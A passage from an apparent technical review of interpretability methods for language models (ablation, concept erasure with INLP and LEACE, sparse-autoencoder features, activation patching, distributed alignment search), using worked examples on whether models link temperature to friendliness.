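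Xu and colleagues describe this only as a potential association, because the models in each pair differ in other ways that their developers have not fully disclosed. Two other results make the association less convincing. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. In the ratings that Chlapanis and colleagues collected, the text-only Qwen3 8B had an average sensory correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.30 for Qwen3-VL 8B, which also learned from images.

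Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026), in *Grounded Concreteness*, made a closer comparison between Llama 3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters and the Llama 3.2 Vision models that Meta built from them, giving all four only text. If learning from images helps a model process language about things people can perceive, the vision models should have their largest advantage on concrete language.

On seven sets of questions, accuracy was 68.0 per cent for the smaller text model and 77.5 per cent for its vision counterpart. The larger text model reached 78.8 per cent and its vision counterpart 85.5 per cent. Roy and colleagues scored each question by the average concreteness of its words, and the vision models' advantage was largest on the most concrete questions.

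One set of questions, PIQA, may explain much of this. Its questions are about how to do everyday physical tasks, and each has two possible answers, so guessing should give about 50 per cent. The smaller text model scored 35.3 per cent and the larger one 54.0, while the vision models scored 71.9 and 74.5. The smaller text model's score is well below chance, which suggests that it often failed to answer in the required format. The larger vision model's second-largest gain (13.6 points) was on questions about social situations, where it is less obvious how images would help.

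Roy and colleagues also grouped words by concreteness and measured the average distance between the models' activation vectors for words in the same group. The vision models had tighter groups, which Roy and colleagues interpret as a benefit of visual grounding for concrete words. But in the smaller pair's original vectors, vision training was associated with tighter groups at every level of concreteness, and the change was largest for the most abstract words, where images should matter least. The average distance for those words fell from 0.67 to 0.55, compared with a fall from 0.57 to 0.50 for the most concrete words.

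A third measure concerned how widely attention spreads. If a position gives a share aⱼ of its attention to each token j, the entropy of its attention is:

H = −(a₁ log a₁ + a₂ log a₂ + … + aₙ log aₙ)

H is 0 when all the attention goes to one token, and about 1.39 when four tokens share it equally. Some psychologists think people need more context to understand abstract words, so Roy and colleagues expected abstract words to have higher entropy. Across layers, the correlation between concreteness and entropy averaged −0.12 in the smaller text model and −0.16 in its vision counterpart. In the larger pair, it averaged −0.02 in the text model and −0.10 in the vision model. These effects are small, and a pair of Qwen2 models showed no significant difference.

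The larger vision model's concreteness ratings were also somewhat closer to people's than the text model's were, especially for concrete words. But Roy and colleagues do not say whether vision training changed the language part of the models. If it only added parts used for images, both models in a pair would process text identically, and vision training could not explain any difference between them.

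Roy and colleagues call their comparison an ablation on perceptual grounding. Leaving images out of training is quite different from removing part of a trained model, however:

effect of training = score of a model trained with images − score of a model trained without them

effect of a component = score of a trained model − score of the same model without the component

In the training comparison, the two models may have different weights throughout, and the one that never sees images can compensate during training by learning more from text. A model that loses a component after training cannot adapt, so its score shows more directly how much it depended on that component.

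Better scores after training with images don't show that the trained model uses visual information. Images might have helped it learn that "vast" is bigger than "large", for example, and it might now store that fact just as a text-only model would. Equal scores wouldn't show that vision is irrelevant either, since a model trained with images and a text-only model could reach the same answers in different ways.

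The Llama comparison also tests the effect of adding images to training rather than removing them. The vision models started as the text models and were trained further, so their advantage might come from the extra training rather than from the images. A better control would be to give the text model the same amount of further training on captions alone.

### Removing concreteness from word vectors

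In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment closer to removing a direction. They showed 40 German speakers sets of three nouns and asked which was the odd one out. From 9,880 choices among 40 nouns, they worked out how similar people find each pair. They then measured the distances between the same nouns' vectors in five models and compared them with people's judgements. The correlation ranged from 0.14 for GPT-2 to 0.53 for word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

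To remove concreteness, they used several hundred other nouns to learn how a word's vector changes with its concreteness rating. They then subtracted the part of each vector that concreteness predicts:

v′ = v − (c·a + b)

Here v is the original vector, c is the word's concreteness, and a and b are vectors that the regression learns. Agreement with people fell by an average of 20.6 per cent. It fell most for word2vec, by 26 per cent, from 0.53 to about 0.39. Removing word frequency, word length or similarity in spelling always lowered agreement by less than 7.6 per cent.

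Concreteness therefore explains some of the agreement between people and models, though about four-fifths of it remained when concreteness was removed. The choice of words may have exaggerated the importance of concreteness. Iaia and colleagues took their nouns from a group with an unusually wide range of concreteness and kept word length within narrow limits, so concreteness had more opportunity to matter than length did. Imageability, which is how easily people can picture something, had a correlation of 0.93 with concreteness among these nouns, yet removing it had a smaller and less consistent effect, which is hard to interpret.

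In what they call an ablation, Iaia and colleagues copied each noun's vector from a model, altered the copy and compared distances. For BERT and GPT-2, they used the vectors that enter the first layer, before attention has combined a word with its context. They never put the altered vectors back into the model, so they didn't test whether the change affected its answers. Removing information from a copy may change the distances, but this doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

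A researcher could make this a causal test by giving the altered vectors to GPT-2, running the remaining layers, and checking whether the model gets worse at choosing the odd noun out.

### Information a model contains but may not use

Chlapanis and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for grounding dimensions in two Gemma 3 models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters. They chose 426 nouns with strongly sensorimotor, emotional, social or abstract meanings, and had another model write sentences ending in each noun. One sentence describes friends jumping out of the dark on someone's birthday and ends with "surprise". They removed the last word and recorded which SAE features were active at the point where the model would predict it. A feature became a candidate if it was typically active for at least five nouns in the same category.

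They then gave the models the 751 nouns from the rating experiment, asked for properties of each, and compared the candidate features' activity with the human ratings. For most dimensions, the best feature correlated with the ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8. The correlations were lower for space, quantity and time. Choosing the best of many candidates inflates these correlations, but with 751 words, chance is unlikely to produce values this high.

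A feature can track human ratings of a dimension without representing that dimension. Claude Opus 4.6 examined what activated some of the features and suggested labels. It labeled a sensory feature "edible foods", which is plausible. But it labeled a feature that correlated with ratings for self-motion "forceful or momentous events", and one that correlated with ratings for time "value-laden outcomes, advantages and setbacks". Chlapanis and colleagues acknowledge that the features also respond to words outside their categories.

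As a check, Chlapanis and colleagues held one feature at a high value for each of five dimensions in the smaller model and repeated the property-listing task. The share of properties in the expected category rose by 14.7 percentage points for the social feature, 9.4 for the internal-state feature, 5.3 for the sensory feature and 4.7 for the motor feature. The magnitude feature raised verbal associations by 1.7 points. The researchers do not treat this as strong evidence about mechanism, because forcing a feature to a high value overrides what the model normally does. The results show that later layers can respond to the feature. To show that those layers normally rely on it, the researchers would have needed to remove the feature and see whether the matching properties became rarer.

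The smaller Gemma model's sensory ratings had a slightly negative correlation with people's, but the activity of one of its features had a correlation of 0.58 with human sensory ratings. The model seems to contain sensory information that it doesn't use when rating words. Alternatively, the information may be present only when the model lists properties, which is when Chlapanis and colleagues measured the feature.

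Yao and colleagues found a similar mismatch using probes. They trained a separate probe on each attention head to tell large concepts from small ones. A probe's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random word for a large concept above a random word for a small one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. For Llama 3 8B, the AUC was 72 per cent for abstract words and 85 per cent for concrete ones. The model's activations therefore held information about the size of both ideas and objects, but the model matched them by size hardly more often than chance.

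The model may not have treated size as relevant, because the question was only which metaphor fit best. When Yao and colleagues told the models to consider semantic size, most of them made choices closer to people's. The same information can evidently affect the answer to one question and not another, so a successful probe doesn't show which tasks depend on the information it detects.

The probes also give weaker support for image training than Yao and colleagues suggest. Yao and colleagues point out that models trained with images generally had higher accuracy, and on abstract words this was true in six of the seven pairs. But the text-only model had a higher AUC on abstract words in four of the seven.

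A probe can succeed on information the model doesn't use, because the probe's weights differ from those of the model's later layers. Suppose two models both have the activation (3, 5) after reading "the welcome was warm", and the second number tracks temperature. The first model judges friendliness by doubling the first number and ignoring the second, which gives 6. The other adds the first number to 0.6 times the second, which also gives 6. A probe for temperature would do equally well on both models. If a researcher sets the second number to zero, the first model's judgement stays at 6 and the other's falls to 3.

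## Removing neurons, directions and features

In the last example, setting one number to zero was enough to distinguish the two models. In a real model, the result can depend on what the researcher chooses to remove, what they put in its place and what they compare the damage with.

### What to put in place of the removed part

Later layers need some number where a neuron's activation used to be, so a researcher who removes a neuron must supply a replacement. If a(x) is the neuron's activation on an input x, the usual choices are:

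- Zero ablation replaces a(x) with 0.
- Mean ablation replaces a(x) with the neuron's average activation over many inputs.
- Resample ablation replaces a(x) with a(x′), the neuron's activation on another input x′, picked at random.

A hypothetical model uses two neurons to judge whether a host is friendly. Each neuron has an activation of 11 when the host is friendly and 9 when the host is unfriendly. The model answers "friendly" if the two activations add up to more than 20, answers "unfriendly" if they add up to less, and guesses if the total is exactly 20. A researcher ablates one of the neurons and tests the model on equal numbers of friendly and unfriendly hosts.

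| Replacement | Total for a friendly host | Total for an unfriendly host | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 18 | 100 |
| Zero | 11 | 9 | 50 |
| Mean (10) | 21 | 19 | 100 |
| Resample (9 or 11) | 20 or 22 | 18 or 20 | 75 |

Zero ablation makes the neuron look more important than it is. The model classifies every host as unfriendly, mostly because it has lost the constant amount of about 10 that the neuron adds whatever the host is like. Mean ablation keeps that amount and removes only the variation, and the model still answers every question correctly using the other neuron. Resampling also keeps the activation in its normal range, but half the time it inserts a value from the wrong kind of host. Some of the fall to 75 per cent therefore comes from these wrong values, not just from the loss of information.

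Mean ablation can also give later layers a value they never normally receive. For example, if a neuron's activation is 0 on half of inputs and 10 on the other half, mean ablation sets it to 5. The choice between zero and mean ablation matters least for neurons that are inactive on most inputs, because their average is close to zero.

### Removing a direction

If temperature varies along a direction rather than in a single neuron, the researcher removes the part of each activation that lies along that direction. For an activation h and a direction u of length one:

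h′ = h − (u·h)u

Multiplying the position u·h by u gives the part of h that lies along u. Subtracting this part moves every activation to position zero along u and leaves the part at right angles to u unchanged. For example, if h is (3, 5) and u is (0, 1), then h′ is (3, 0).

This is zero ablation applied to a direction. The corresponding mean ablation uses m, the average of u·h over many inputs:

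h′ = h − (u·h − m)u

Both formulas remove the differences between inputs along u, but the second keeps activations closer to the values later layers normally receive. To remove a subspace, a researcher subtracts the component of h along each of several orthogonal directions.

A researcher can also remove only part of an activation's component along a direction. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) multiplies the component it subtracts by a strength α. An α of 1 removes the whole component, 0.5 removes half, and 2 reverses its sign. The study also compares two directions, one for deference to authoritative sources and one for agreement with the user. It removes each direction from both deference prompts and agreement prompts, to test whether each removal has the most effect on its own kind of prompt.

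Removing a direction in one place may not be enough. If a researcher removes the temperature direction only at the word "welcome", an attention head in a later layer can copy the temperature information again from "warm". Researchers can guard against this by removing the direction at every position and in every layer.

### Amnesic probing and its successors

Early work on removing directions dealt with grammar. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides. To test whether BERT uses grammatical information such as parts of speech, they removed that information from its activations and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

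Researchers can remove part-of-speech information from a model's activations with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a linear classifier to predict the part of speech from the activations, then remove the directions the classifier relies on. The remaining activations may still contain some of the information, so the researchers train another classifier on them and remove its directions too. They stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

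In the main experiment, the word to be predicted was left in BERT's input, and BERT predicted it correctly 94.12 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 61.92 per cent when Elazar and colleagues removed directions that encoded 12 broad parts of speech, but only to 89.65 per cent when they removed the same number of random directions. BERT therefore seems to have relied on something specific to parts of speech.

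Removing information about phrase boundaries, by contrast, raised BERT's accuracy slightly, from 94.00 to 94.21 per cent. Before the removal, a probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for guessing the most common answer. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, how well a probe could read a property had almost no relation to how much removing it lowered BERT's accuracy. BERT's last layers contained information about phrase boundaries that the final prediction did not depend on, though earlier layers may have used it.

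INLP often removes far more than the researcher intends. Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations to erase the grammatical relations between words. Accuracy fell to 7.05 per cent, but removing 738 random directions also lowered it to 12.31 per cent, a drop about 94 per cent as large.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of these tests and compared INLP with two methods that remove fewer directions. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average activation of all other classes to the average activation of that class. LEACE also uses class averages. The table gives BERT's accuracy after each removal, with its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions in brackets.

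| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations (41 classes) | 8.74 (4.67) | 79.49 (93.98) | 86.82 (93.71) |
| Detailed parts of speech (45 classes) | 14.60 (4.86) | 65.39 (93.85) | 70.96 (94.01) |
| Broad parts of speech (12 classes) | 72.95 (90.21) | 86.87 (94.05) | 90.18 (93.95) |

For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more damage than INLP, so the INLP results don't provide evidence that BERT uses those properties. The other methods did more damage than random removal in every case. Erasing grammatical relations lowered BERT's accuracy by about 85 percentage points with INLP and 7 with LEACE, although a probe could barely recover the relations after either method. If a study reports only the fall in accuracy, that fall may reflect the removal method more than the model.

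Both teams also supplied BERT with the correct labels for the erased grammatical relations and retrained its output layer. If BERT fails only because it lacks this information, its accuracy should recover. In the experiments of Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, accuracy recovered to about 97 per cent after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87 per cent after INLP, which had evidently erased other information as well.

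*LEACE* (2023) introduced the method of the same name, short for least-squares concept erasure, and proved exactly when erasure succeeds. No linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average activation. For two classes, such as sentences about hot and cold things, the formula reduces to:

h′ = h − (w·(h − μ))d

Here d is the average activation for hot sentences minus the average for cold ones, μ is the overall average, and w is a set of weights for which w·d = 1. The formula subtracts d more from the hot average than from the cold one, which makes the two averages equal. The weights also account for how widely activations vary in other directions, which keeps the total change as small as possible. Because the formula subtracts μ first, it moves the erased part to its average rather than to zero.

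LEACE can be applied to any sentence in a running model, because it needs only the activation to calculate what to subtract. Iaia and colleagues removed concreteness from word vectors by subtracting an amount that depended on each word's rating, so their method works only for words that have been rated.

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose cold sentences lie at −1 and 1 along some line, and hot sentences at −3 and 3. Both groups have an average of 0, so LEACE removes nothing. A pair of neurons could still separate the groups by measuring distance from zero, and a transformer's MLP layers can compute this. If a model's judgments of friendliness remain accurate after LEACE has erased temperature, the model may still be using temperature in a nonlinear form that LEACE does not remove.

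### A temperature direction that contains friendliness

An accurate formula does not help if the direction is wrong. Suppose a model represents temperature only on axis 1 of its activations and friendliness only on axis 2. A researcher collects sentences about hot and cold things to find the temperature direction. Many of the hot sentences describe evenings by the fire with kind hosts, and many of the cold ones describe being left outside by unkind hosts. The hot sentences average (0.4, 0.3) and the cold ones average (−0.4, −0.3). Their difference is u = (0.8, 0.6), which the researcher takes to be the temperature direction.

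The researcher then removes u and tests the model on a sentence about a friendly host that does not mention temperature, with activation h = (0, 0.8):

u·h = 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

h′ = (0, 0.8) − 0.48 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.384, 0.512)

The removal lowers the host's friendliness from 0.8 to 0.512, or by 36 per cent. The model has no connection between temperature and friendliness, but the drop makes it look as if it judges friendliness partly by temperature, as the metaphor account predicts. The removal also changes the sentence's temperature from neutral to cold, at −0.384.

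The usual checks would not reveal the error. The activation for a sentence about hot soup changes from (1, 0) to (0.36, −0.48), so literal temperature falls by 64 per cent and the removal appears to have worked. If the model represents fairness on a third axis, fairness does not change. Sensory reuse and metaphorical mapping predict this pattern in the four-task design.

Comparing u with a random direction makes the false result look more convincing. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, removing a random direction takes away on average 1/4,096 of friendliness, or about 0.02 per cent. Removing u takes away 36 per cent, because the share lost is the square of u's component along the friendliness axis (0.6² = 0.36). If the error were smaller and that component were 0.3, the loss would be only 9 per cent.

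LEACE does not solve the problem, and He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that no method of its kind can. Applied to this case, their argument is about averages. Suppose an eraser removes every average difference between hot and cold among sentences about friendly hosts, and does the same among sentences about unfriendly hosts. The friendly sentences then have a single average activation F, and the unfriendly ones have an average U. If friendly hosts appear in a share p of the hot sentences and a share q of the cold ones, the overall averages for hot and cold differ by:

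(pF + (1 − p)U) − (qF + (1 − q)U) = (p − q)(F − U)

LEACE forces this difference to be zero. When p and q differ, as they do in the fireside sample, F must equal U, so no linear classifier can tell friendly hosts from unfriendly ones either. The researcher must either lose the information about friendliness or leave some temperature information within each group.

He and colleagues worked with images, including chest X-rays in which a chest tube often goes with a collapsed lung. Using LEACE to erase information about tubes made it harder to diagnose collapsed lungs from what remained. When they instead erased the differences between patients with and without tubes within each diagnosis separately, they recovered most of that loss.

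The same remedy would work for temperature. The researcher would compare hot and cold sentences about friendly hosts, such as one who serves iced tea and asks after everyone's family, and then do the same for unfriendly hosts, such as one who shouts at guests in a sweltering kitchen. In the worked example, both comparisons give a direction of (1, 0), and removing it leaves the friendly host at (0, 0.8). But this corrects only for associations the researcher has thought of. A sample that balances friendliness might still mix temperature with intensity or with being indoors.

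### Removing sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labelled examples, so the researcher does not have to choose sentences about hot and cold things. But its features bring other problems. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and separates claims that researchers often conflate: that a feature's label is accurate, that the feature is useful for controlling the model, and that the model relies on it. The truth of one does not guarantee the others.

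An SAE rebuilds each activation imperfectly, so the full equation includes an error e:

h = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + e

A researcher who sets f₁ to zero and gives the model the rebuilt activation also discards e. The model may then do worse because of the error rather than because of the missing feature. To avoid this, the researcher can subtract only the feature's own contribution from the original activation:

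h′ = h − f₁d₁

Suppose an activation h is (3, 5), a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs it as (2.6, 4.7), and a feature labelled "warmth" contributes (0, 1.5). Removing the feature from the reconstruction gives (2.6, 3.2), which changes the first number even though the feature contributes nothing to it. Subtracting the feature from h instead gives (3, 3.5). Researchers can also measure the damage from reconstruction alone by passing activations through the SAE without changing any feature.

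Even careful subtraction may remove too little of a concept. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that an SAE may split a concept across several features, or a specialised feature may take over part of a broader one. For example, "warmth" might be inactive on sentences about tea because a feature for hot drinks covers them. A researcher who ablated "warmth" and found no effect on friendliness would have removed only part of the model's representation of temperature.

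Labels need their own tests, because a good interpretability score does not show that a feature reflects anything the model has learned. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a study in which, in several settings, SAEs trained on models with randomised weights scored about as well as SAEs trained on normal models. They therefore recommend checking a label against examples that are easy to confuse with it. For "warmth", these would include sentences that are only about kindness or only about heat.

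When researchers know which concept they want to study, a direction derived from labelled sentences may work better than an SAE. In one benchmark in the survey, researchers tried to make a Llama model answer in a particular language. Steering with a difference between average activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for the same approach using SAE features. The two settings used different layers, so the gap may not be entirely due to the SAE. SAEs are more useful for finding structure that nobody thought to look for, such as a feature that responds to both heat and kindness.

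### Comparing the damage

Removing almost anything from a model can make it worse. Researchers therefore remove random components of equal size and count only the extra damage. If both removals start from the same baseline, the specific effect is:

specific effect = score after random removal − score after targeted removal

Ablating the same number of neurons can change a model's activations by different amounts. If one set of 100 neurons is usually much more active than another, setting it to zero changes the activations much more. Directions have the same problem, because an activation usually has only a very small component along a random direction. In an experiment that inserted concepts into a model, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addressed this by inserting a random direction at the same strength as the concept's own. The study also tested deletion and insertion separately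 to find which was responsible for the effect of replacing one concept with another.

Removing another meaningful direction is often a harder test than removing a random one. *Authority Bias in Language Models* removes a direction for the model's role as an assistant as a control. To test whether judgements of friendliness depend on the temperature direction in particular, a researcher could remove the direction for brightness or weight, which are also physical scales that English speakers use as metaphors. If that harmed the judgements as much as removing the temperature direction did, temperature would have no special role in them.

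Researchers can use unrelated tasks, such as the fairness questions in the four-task design, to check whether an ablation has damaged the model's general abilities, but only if those tasks are about as difficult as the main task.

Researchers should also measure how well the model still predicts ordinary text. The usual measure is perplexity, calculated from the probabilities p₁ to p_N that the model gives to the N tokens that actually occur:

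perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If removing the temperature direction raises perplexity from 10 to 10.2, the model's general ability to predict text is nearly intact. If perplexity rises to 40, the removal has damaged that ability, and any fall in friendliness judgements is weak evidence that they depend on the temperature direction in particular. Elazar and colleagues also compared the model's full set of word probabilities before and after each removal, which can reveal damage even when the most likely word stays the same.

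### Neurons that track concreteness

*Do LLMs Encode Human-Aligned Representations of Semantic Concreteness?* (Yao, Duan and colleagues, 2026), an abstract for the 2026 meeting of the Society for the Neurobiology of Language, uses some of these controls. This is a different team from the one that studied metaphors of size. They found the MLP neurons in Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B that contributed most to predicting human concreteness ratings and set their activations to zero. They then measured the correlation between each model's ratings and people's, and compared the result with random ablation.

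| | Gemma2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation before ablation | 0.472 | 0.740 |
| After random ablation | 0.423 | 0.695 |
| After ablating concreteness neurons | 0.189 | 0.660 |
| Drop from ablating concreteness neurons | 0.283 | 0.080 |
| Drop from random ablation | 0.049 | 0.045 |
| Random drop as a share of the targeted drop | 17% | 56% |

In Gemma, random ablation accounts for only about a sixth of the drop, which leaves a specific effect of 0.234. In Qwen, it accounts for more than half, and the specific effect is only 0.035. Qwen may spread information about concreteness over more neurons, or the selection may have missed important neurons. The abstract does not report how many neurons the researchers removed or how much the result varied between random sets, so it is hard to know whether an effect as small as 0.035 is reliable.

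Setting the neurons to zero may also have exaggerated the effect. Neurons that contribute strongly to a prediction may be more active than average, in which case zeroing them disturbs the model more than zeroing random ones. Mean ablation would help separate this disturbance from the loss of information about concreteness.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether the concreteness neurons help predict brain activity. They trained regressions to predict people's brain scans from the models' activations, and scored how closely the predictions matched the scans. In the angular gyrus, a brain region that earlier imaging studies link to concrete concepts, removing the concreteness neurons lowered the score by 0.042 for Gemma and 0.010 for Qwen. Random ablation raised it by 0.004 for Gemma and 0.032 for Qwen.

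These changes are small compared with the models' overall scores, which are about 0.56 if we take the larger of the two results reported for each model. In Qwen, about three-quarters of the difference between targeted and random ablation comes from the score rising after random ablation. Concreteness doesn't explain why removing random neurons would improve the predictions, so the scores may vary by that much anyway.

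The brain scores also measure something different from the ratings. Yao and colleagues trained new regressions on the activations after each ablation, so a lower score means that the remaining activations contain less information about the brain scans. A lower score does not show that the model used the lost information.

At least in Gemma, the neurons that predict how concrete a word is have a causal effect on the model's concreteness ratings. In the four-task design, this corresponds to checking that removing temperature harms judgements of literal temperature. To learn whether abstract concepts depend on the same neurons, a researcher would have to ablate them and test the model on questions about fairness or friendliness.

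### A subspace for concepts in Llama 3.1

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed something much larger than a set of neurons. (This is not the Xu team that compared models' word ratings with people's.) They asked models for the word that fits a description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". With 24 worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B gave a correct word about 88 per cent of the time.

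The researchers then looked for structure that stays the same from one layer to the next. From about the middle of the model onwards, they found a subspace in which the concepts keep nearly the same pattern of similarities to one another. It has about 1,180 dimensions out of 8,192, or 14 per cent. If P is the operation that keeps only the part of an activation inside the subspace, they tested it with two interventions:

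ablation: h′ = h − Ph

isolation: h′ = Ph

Ablation tests whether the model needs the subspace, and isolation tests whether the subspace is enough on its own. The controls were random subspaces of 1,180 dimensions, tested the same way.

Ablating the conceptual subspace did much more damage than ablating a random one. The effect was largest around layers 44 to 45 and 77 to 78, where the log-probability of the correct word fell by more than 1. If the logarithms are natural, the word's probability fell to less than 37 per cent of its original value. When the researchers instead kept only the conceptual subspace, the model performed almost as well as before, except in the last few layers.

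The model did not fail completely after ablation, and Xu and colleagues suggest that it has partly redundant ways of reaching the answer. Ablation also did less damage when the prompt contained more examples.

The random subspaces had as many dimensions as the conceptual one but probably didn't contain the same share of the activation. A random subspace with 14 per cent of the dimensions holds about 14 per cent of an activation's squared length on average. The conceptual subspace may well hold more, because the search for it favoured directions along which activations vary a lot, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the extra damage could therefore come from removing more of the activation. A fairer control would be a subspace that contains as much variation as the conceptual one but is unrelated to the similarities between concepts.

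The experiment provides good evidence that the model uses an organised set of relations between concepts, but it tests abstract structure rather than sensory content. Xu and colleagues use "abstract" to mean that the structure stays the same when the wording and examples change. The main task used 1,854 concrete objects, and the method doesn't separate the subspace's information about how an object looks or feels from its information about the object's category, its uses or the words people use to describe it. "Moon" could be close to "sun" in the subspace because both are round and bright, or because both belong to astronomy.

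A follow-up could use the Lancaster norms to find the directions within the subspace that track ratings for touch or vision, remove only those, and ask the model to identify abstract words such as "justice" from their definitions. If its accuracy fell more than after removing equally large directions that track something non-sensory, such as word frequency, that would be some evidence that the model reuses sensory representations for abstract concepts.

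### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that removes a direction for a literal source domain, such as temperature, and measures the effect on an abstract target domain, such as friendliness. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) studies a closely related subject, but it looks for a direction that represents whether language is metaphorical. A model could have such a direction whether or not it uses its representation of temperature to represent friendliness.

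The closest experiment on temperature is in *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026), which studied Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. One test compared "The hot dog was", which Phi-2 continues as a sentence about food, with "The cold dog was", which it continues as one about an animal. The difference between the two prompts' activations had components for edibility, being a pet and temperature. Tuomi moved the "cold dog" activation towards "hot dog" along each component in turn and measured how far the prediction shifted from an animal (0) to food (1).

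At layer 20, edibility alone gave 0.03 and the pet direction alone gave 0.01, but together they gave 0.98. Temperature gave 0.00 alone and added almost nothing to the other two. The model's activation contained temperature, as expected after the word "hot", but temperature had almost no effect on whether the model treated the phrase as food. For this familiar phrase, at least, Phi-2 behaved as if "hot dog" had a meaning of its own.

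Tuomi also compared literal and metaphorical uses of "cold", such as ice in a bucket and a cold reception at a party. Subtracting the difference between the two from the literal sentence shifted the predicted next word from temperature towards emotion, with "tense" becoming more likely. This is only partly a removal, because subtracting what distinguishes the literal use from the metaphorical one also adds the metaphorical use. A model with two separate senses of "cold" would respond the same way. The sentences also ended differently, one with "The temperature was" and the other with "The atmosphere was", so the direction may partly represent those words.

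Removing temperature and then asking about kindness in sentences without temperature words would separate these accounts, but Tuomi did not run this test. It would need care because concept directions can overlap. In the "hot dog" results, the directions had a cosine of 0.37, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical directions, so removing one takes away 0.37², or about 14 per cent, of the other. If a temperature direction overlapped with friendliness to the same degree just because of the sentences a researcher chose, removing it could modestly reduce friendliness even if the model had never connected the two.

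## Swapping and adding representations

If removing part of a model makes it worse at judging friendliness, the model probably needed something in that part. But damage can reduce accuracy in many ways, so the drop doesn't show what the part represents. A researcher can make a more specific prediction by changing the part's value instead of removing it. For example, if a direction represents temperature, moving an activation from the hot end to the cold end should make the model describe hot soup as cold.

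### Activation patching on one pair of sentences

Activation patching replaces an activation from one input with the activation from another and measures the change in output. In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Shihui Li, Mette Andersen and Martha Lewis used it to find where models represent whether a sentence is literal or metaphorical. One of their pairs was "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry". The model saw four example sentences labelled "literal" or "metaphoric", then one sentence from the pair, and had to supply its label. The procedure has five steps:

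1. Run the model on "The wit is dry" and save its activation at every token and layer.
2. Run the model on "The skin is dry", which it should label "literal".
3. At one token in one layer, replace the activation with the saved one and let the later layers run as usual.
4. Record the log-probability of "metaphoric" minus the log-probability of "literal".
5. Repeat for every other token and layer.

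Suppose the model gives "metaphoric" a probability of 0.05 and "literal" 0.90 before the swap, and 0.60 and 0.30 after it. With natural logarithms, the difference in step 4 rises from ln(0.05/0.90) = −2.89 to ln(0.60/0.30) = 0.69, so the swapped activation has shifted it by 3.58 towards "metaphoric".

Unsurprisingly, Li and colleagues found large effects at the word that differs between the sentences and at the final colon, where the model predicts the label. They also found large effects at the full stop that ends the sentence and at the word just before it. A full stop has little meaning of its own, so its activation must contain information that attention heads brought in from earlier words. In Llama 3.1 8B, swapping the full stop's activation had the most influence at layer 11 of 32.

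Swapping the whole activation shows where the information is, but not what it is. The activation at the full stop may encode that the sentence is metaphorical, but it may also encode that the sentence is about wit or a person's mind, and the swap transfers all of this at once.

Swapping can show that a representation influences a model's judgement even when removing it does not reduce accuracy. In the earlier example of a model with two neurons, mean ablation of one neuron left accuracy at 100 per cent. But if a researcher gives that neuron its value for an unfriendly host while the model reads about a friendly one, the model's judgement is no better than a guess.

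### Distributed alignment search

To find out which part of the full stop's activation matters, Li and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS). This method learns a subspace whose contents, when swapped between inputs, change the output as a hypothesis predicts. If h is the activation for the sentence the model is reading and s is the activation for the other sentence, the swap is:

h′ = h − RRᵀh + RRᵀs

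R is a matrix whose k columns are vectors of length one, at right angles to each other. These columns span a k-dimensional subspace, and RRᵀh is the part of h that lies inside it. The formula replaces this part with the corresponding part of s. For example, if h is (3, 5), s is (7, 1) and the subspace is the second axis, then h′ is (3, 1).

DAS starts with some subspace, then repeatedly makes a swap and adjusts R so that the predicted new answer becomes more likely relative to the original one. The model's own weights stay fixed. Li and colleagues did this for 1,000 steps, alternating between making metaphorical sentences look literal and making literal ones look metaphorical. Although they describe swapping between individual sentences, their formula replaces s with the average activation of the target class.

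Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the model gives the output the hypothesis predicts:

IIA = swaps that give the predicted answer / all swaps

Here, the predicted answer is the opposite label, so a swap that does nothing scores 0 on sentences the model had labelled correctly. An IIA of 0.5 might come from a subspace that only biases the model towards one label. If half the test sentences are literal, a subspace that pushes every answer towards "metaphoric" flips the answers for all the literal sentences and none of the others, so it scores 0.5.

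### One subspace for eight source domains

Li and colleagues trained DAS on adjectives from eight source domains: clarity, depth, light, strength, substance, taste, temperature and texture. Each adjective appeared with nouns that make it literal ("warm coffee") and nouns that make it metaphorical ("warm welcome"). They trained one subspace on all eight domains pooled and a separate subspace on each domain, then compared the pooled subspace with each separate one on held-out sentences from that domain. The table gives the IIA over all domains, followed by the results for depth and temperature.

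| Model | All domains, pooled | Depth, trained on depth | Depth, pooled | Temperature, trained on temperature | Temperature, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.793 | 0.343 | 0.910 | 0.470 | 0.568 |
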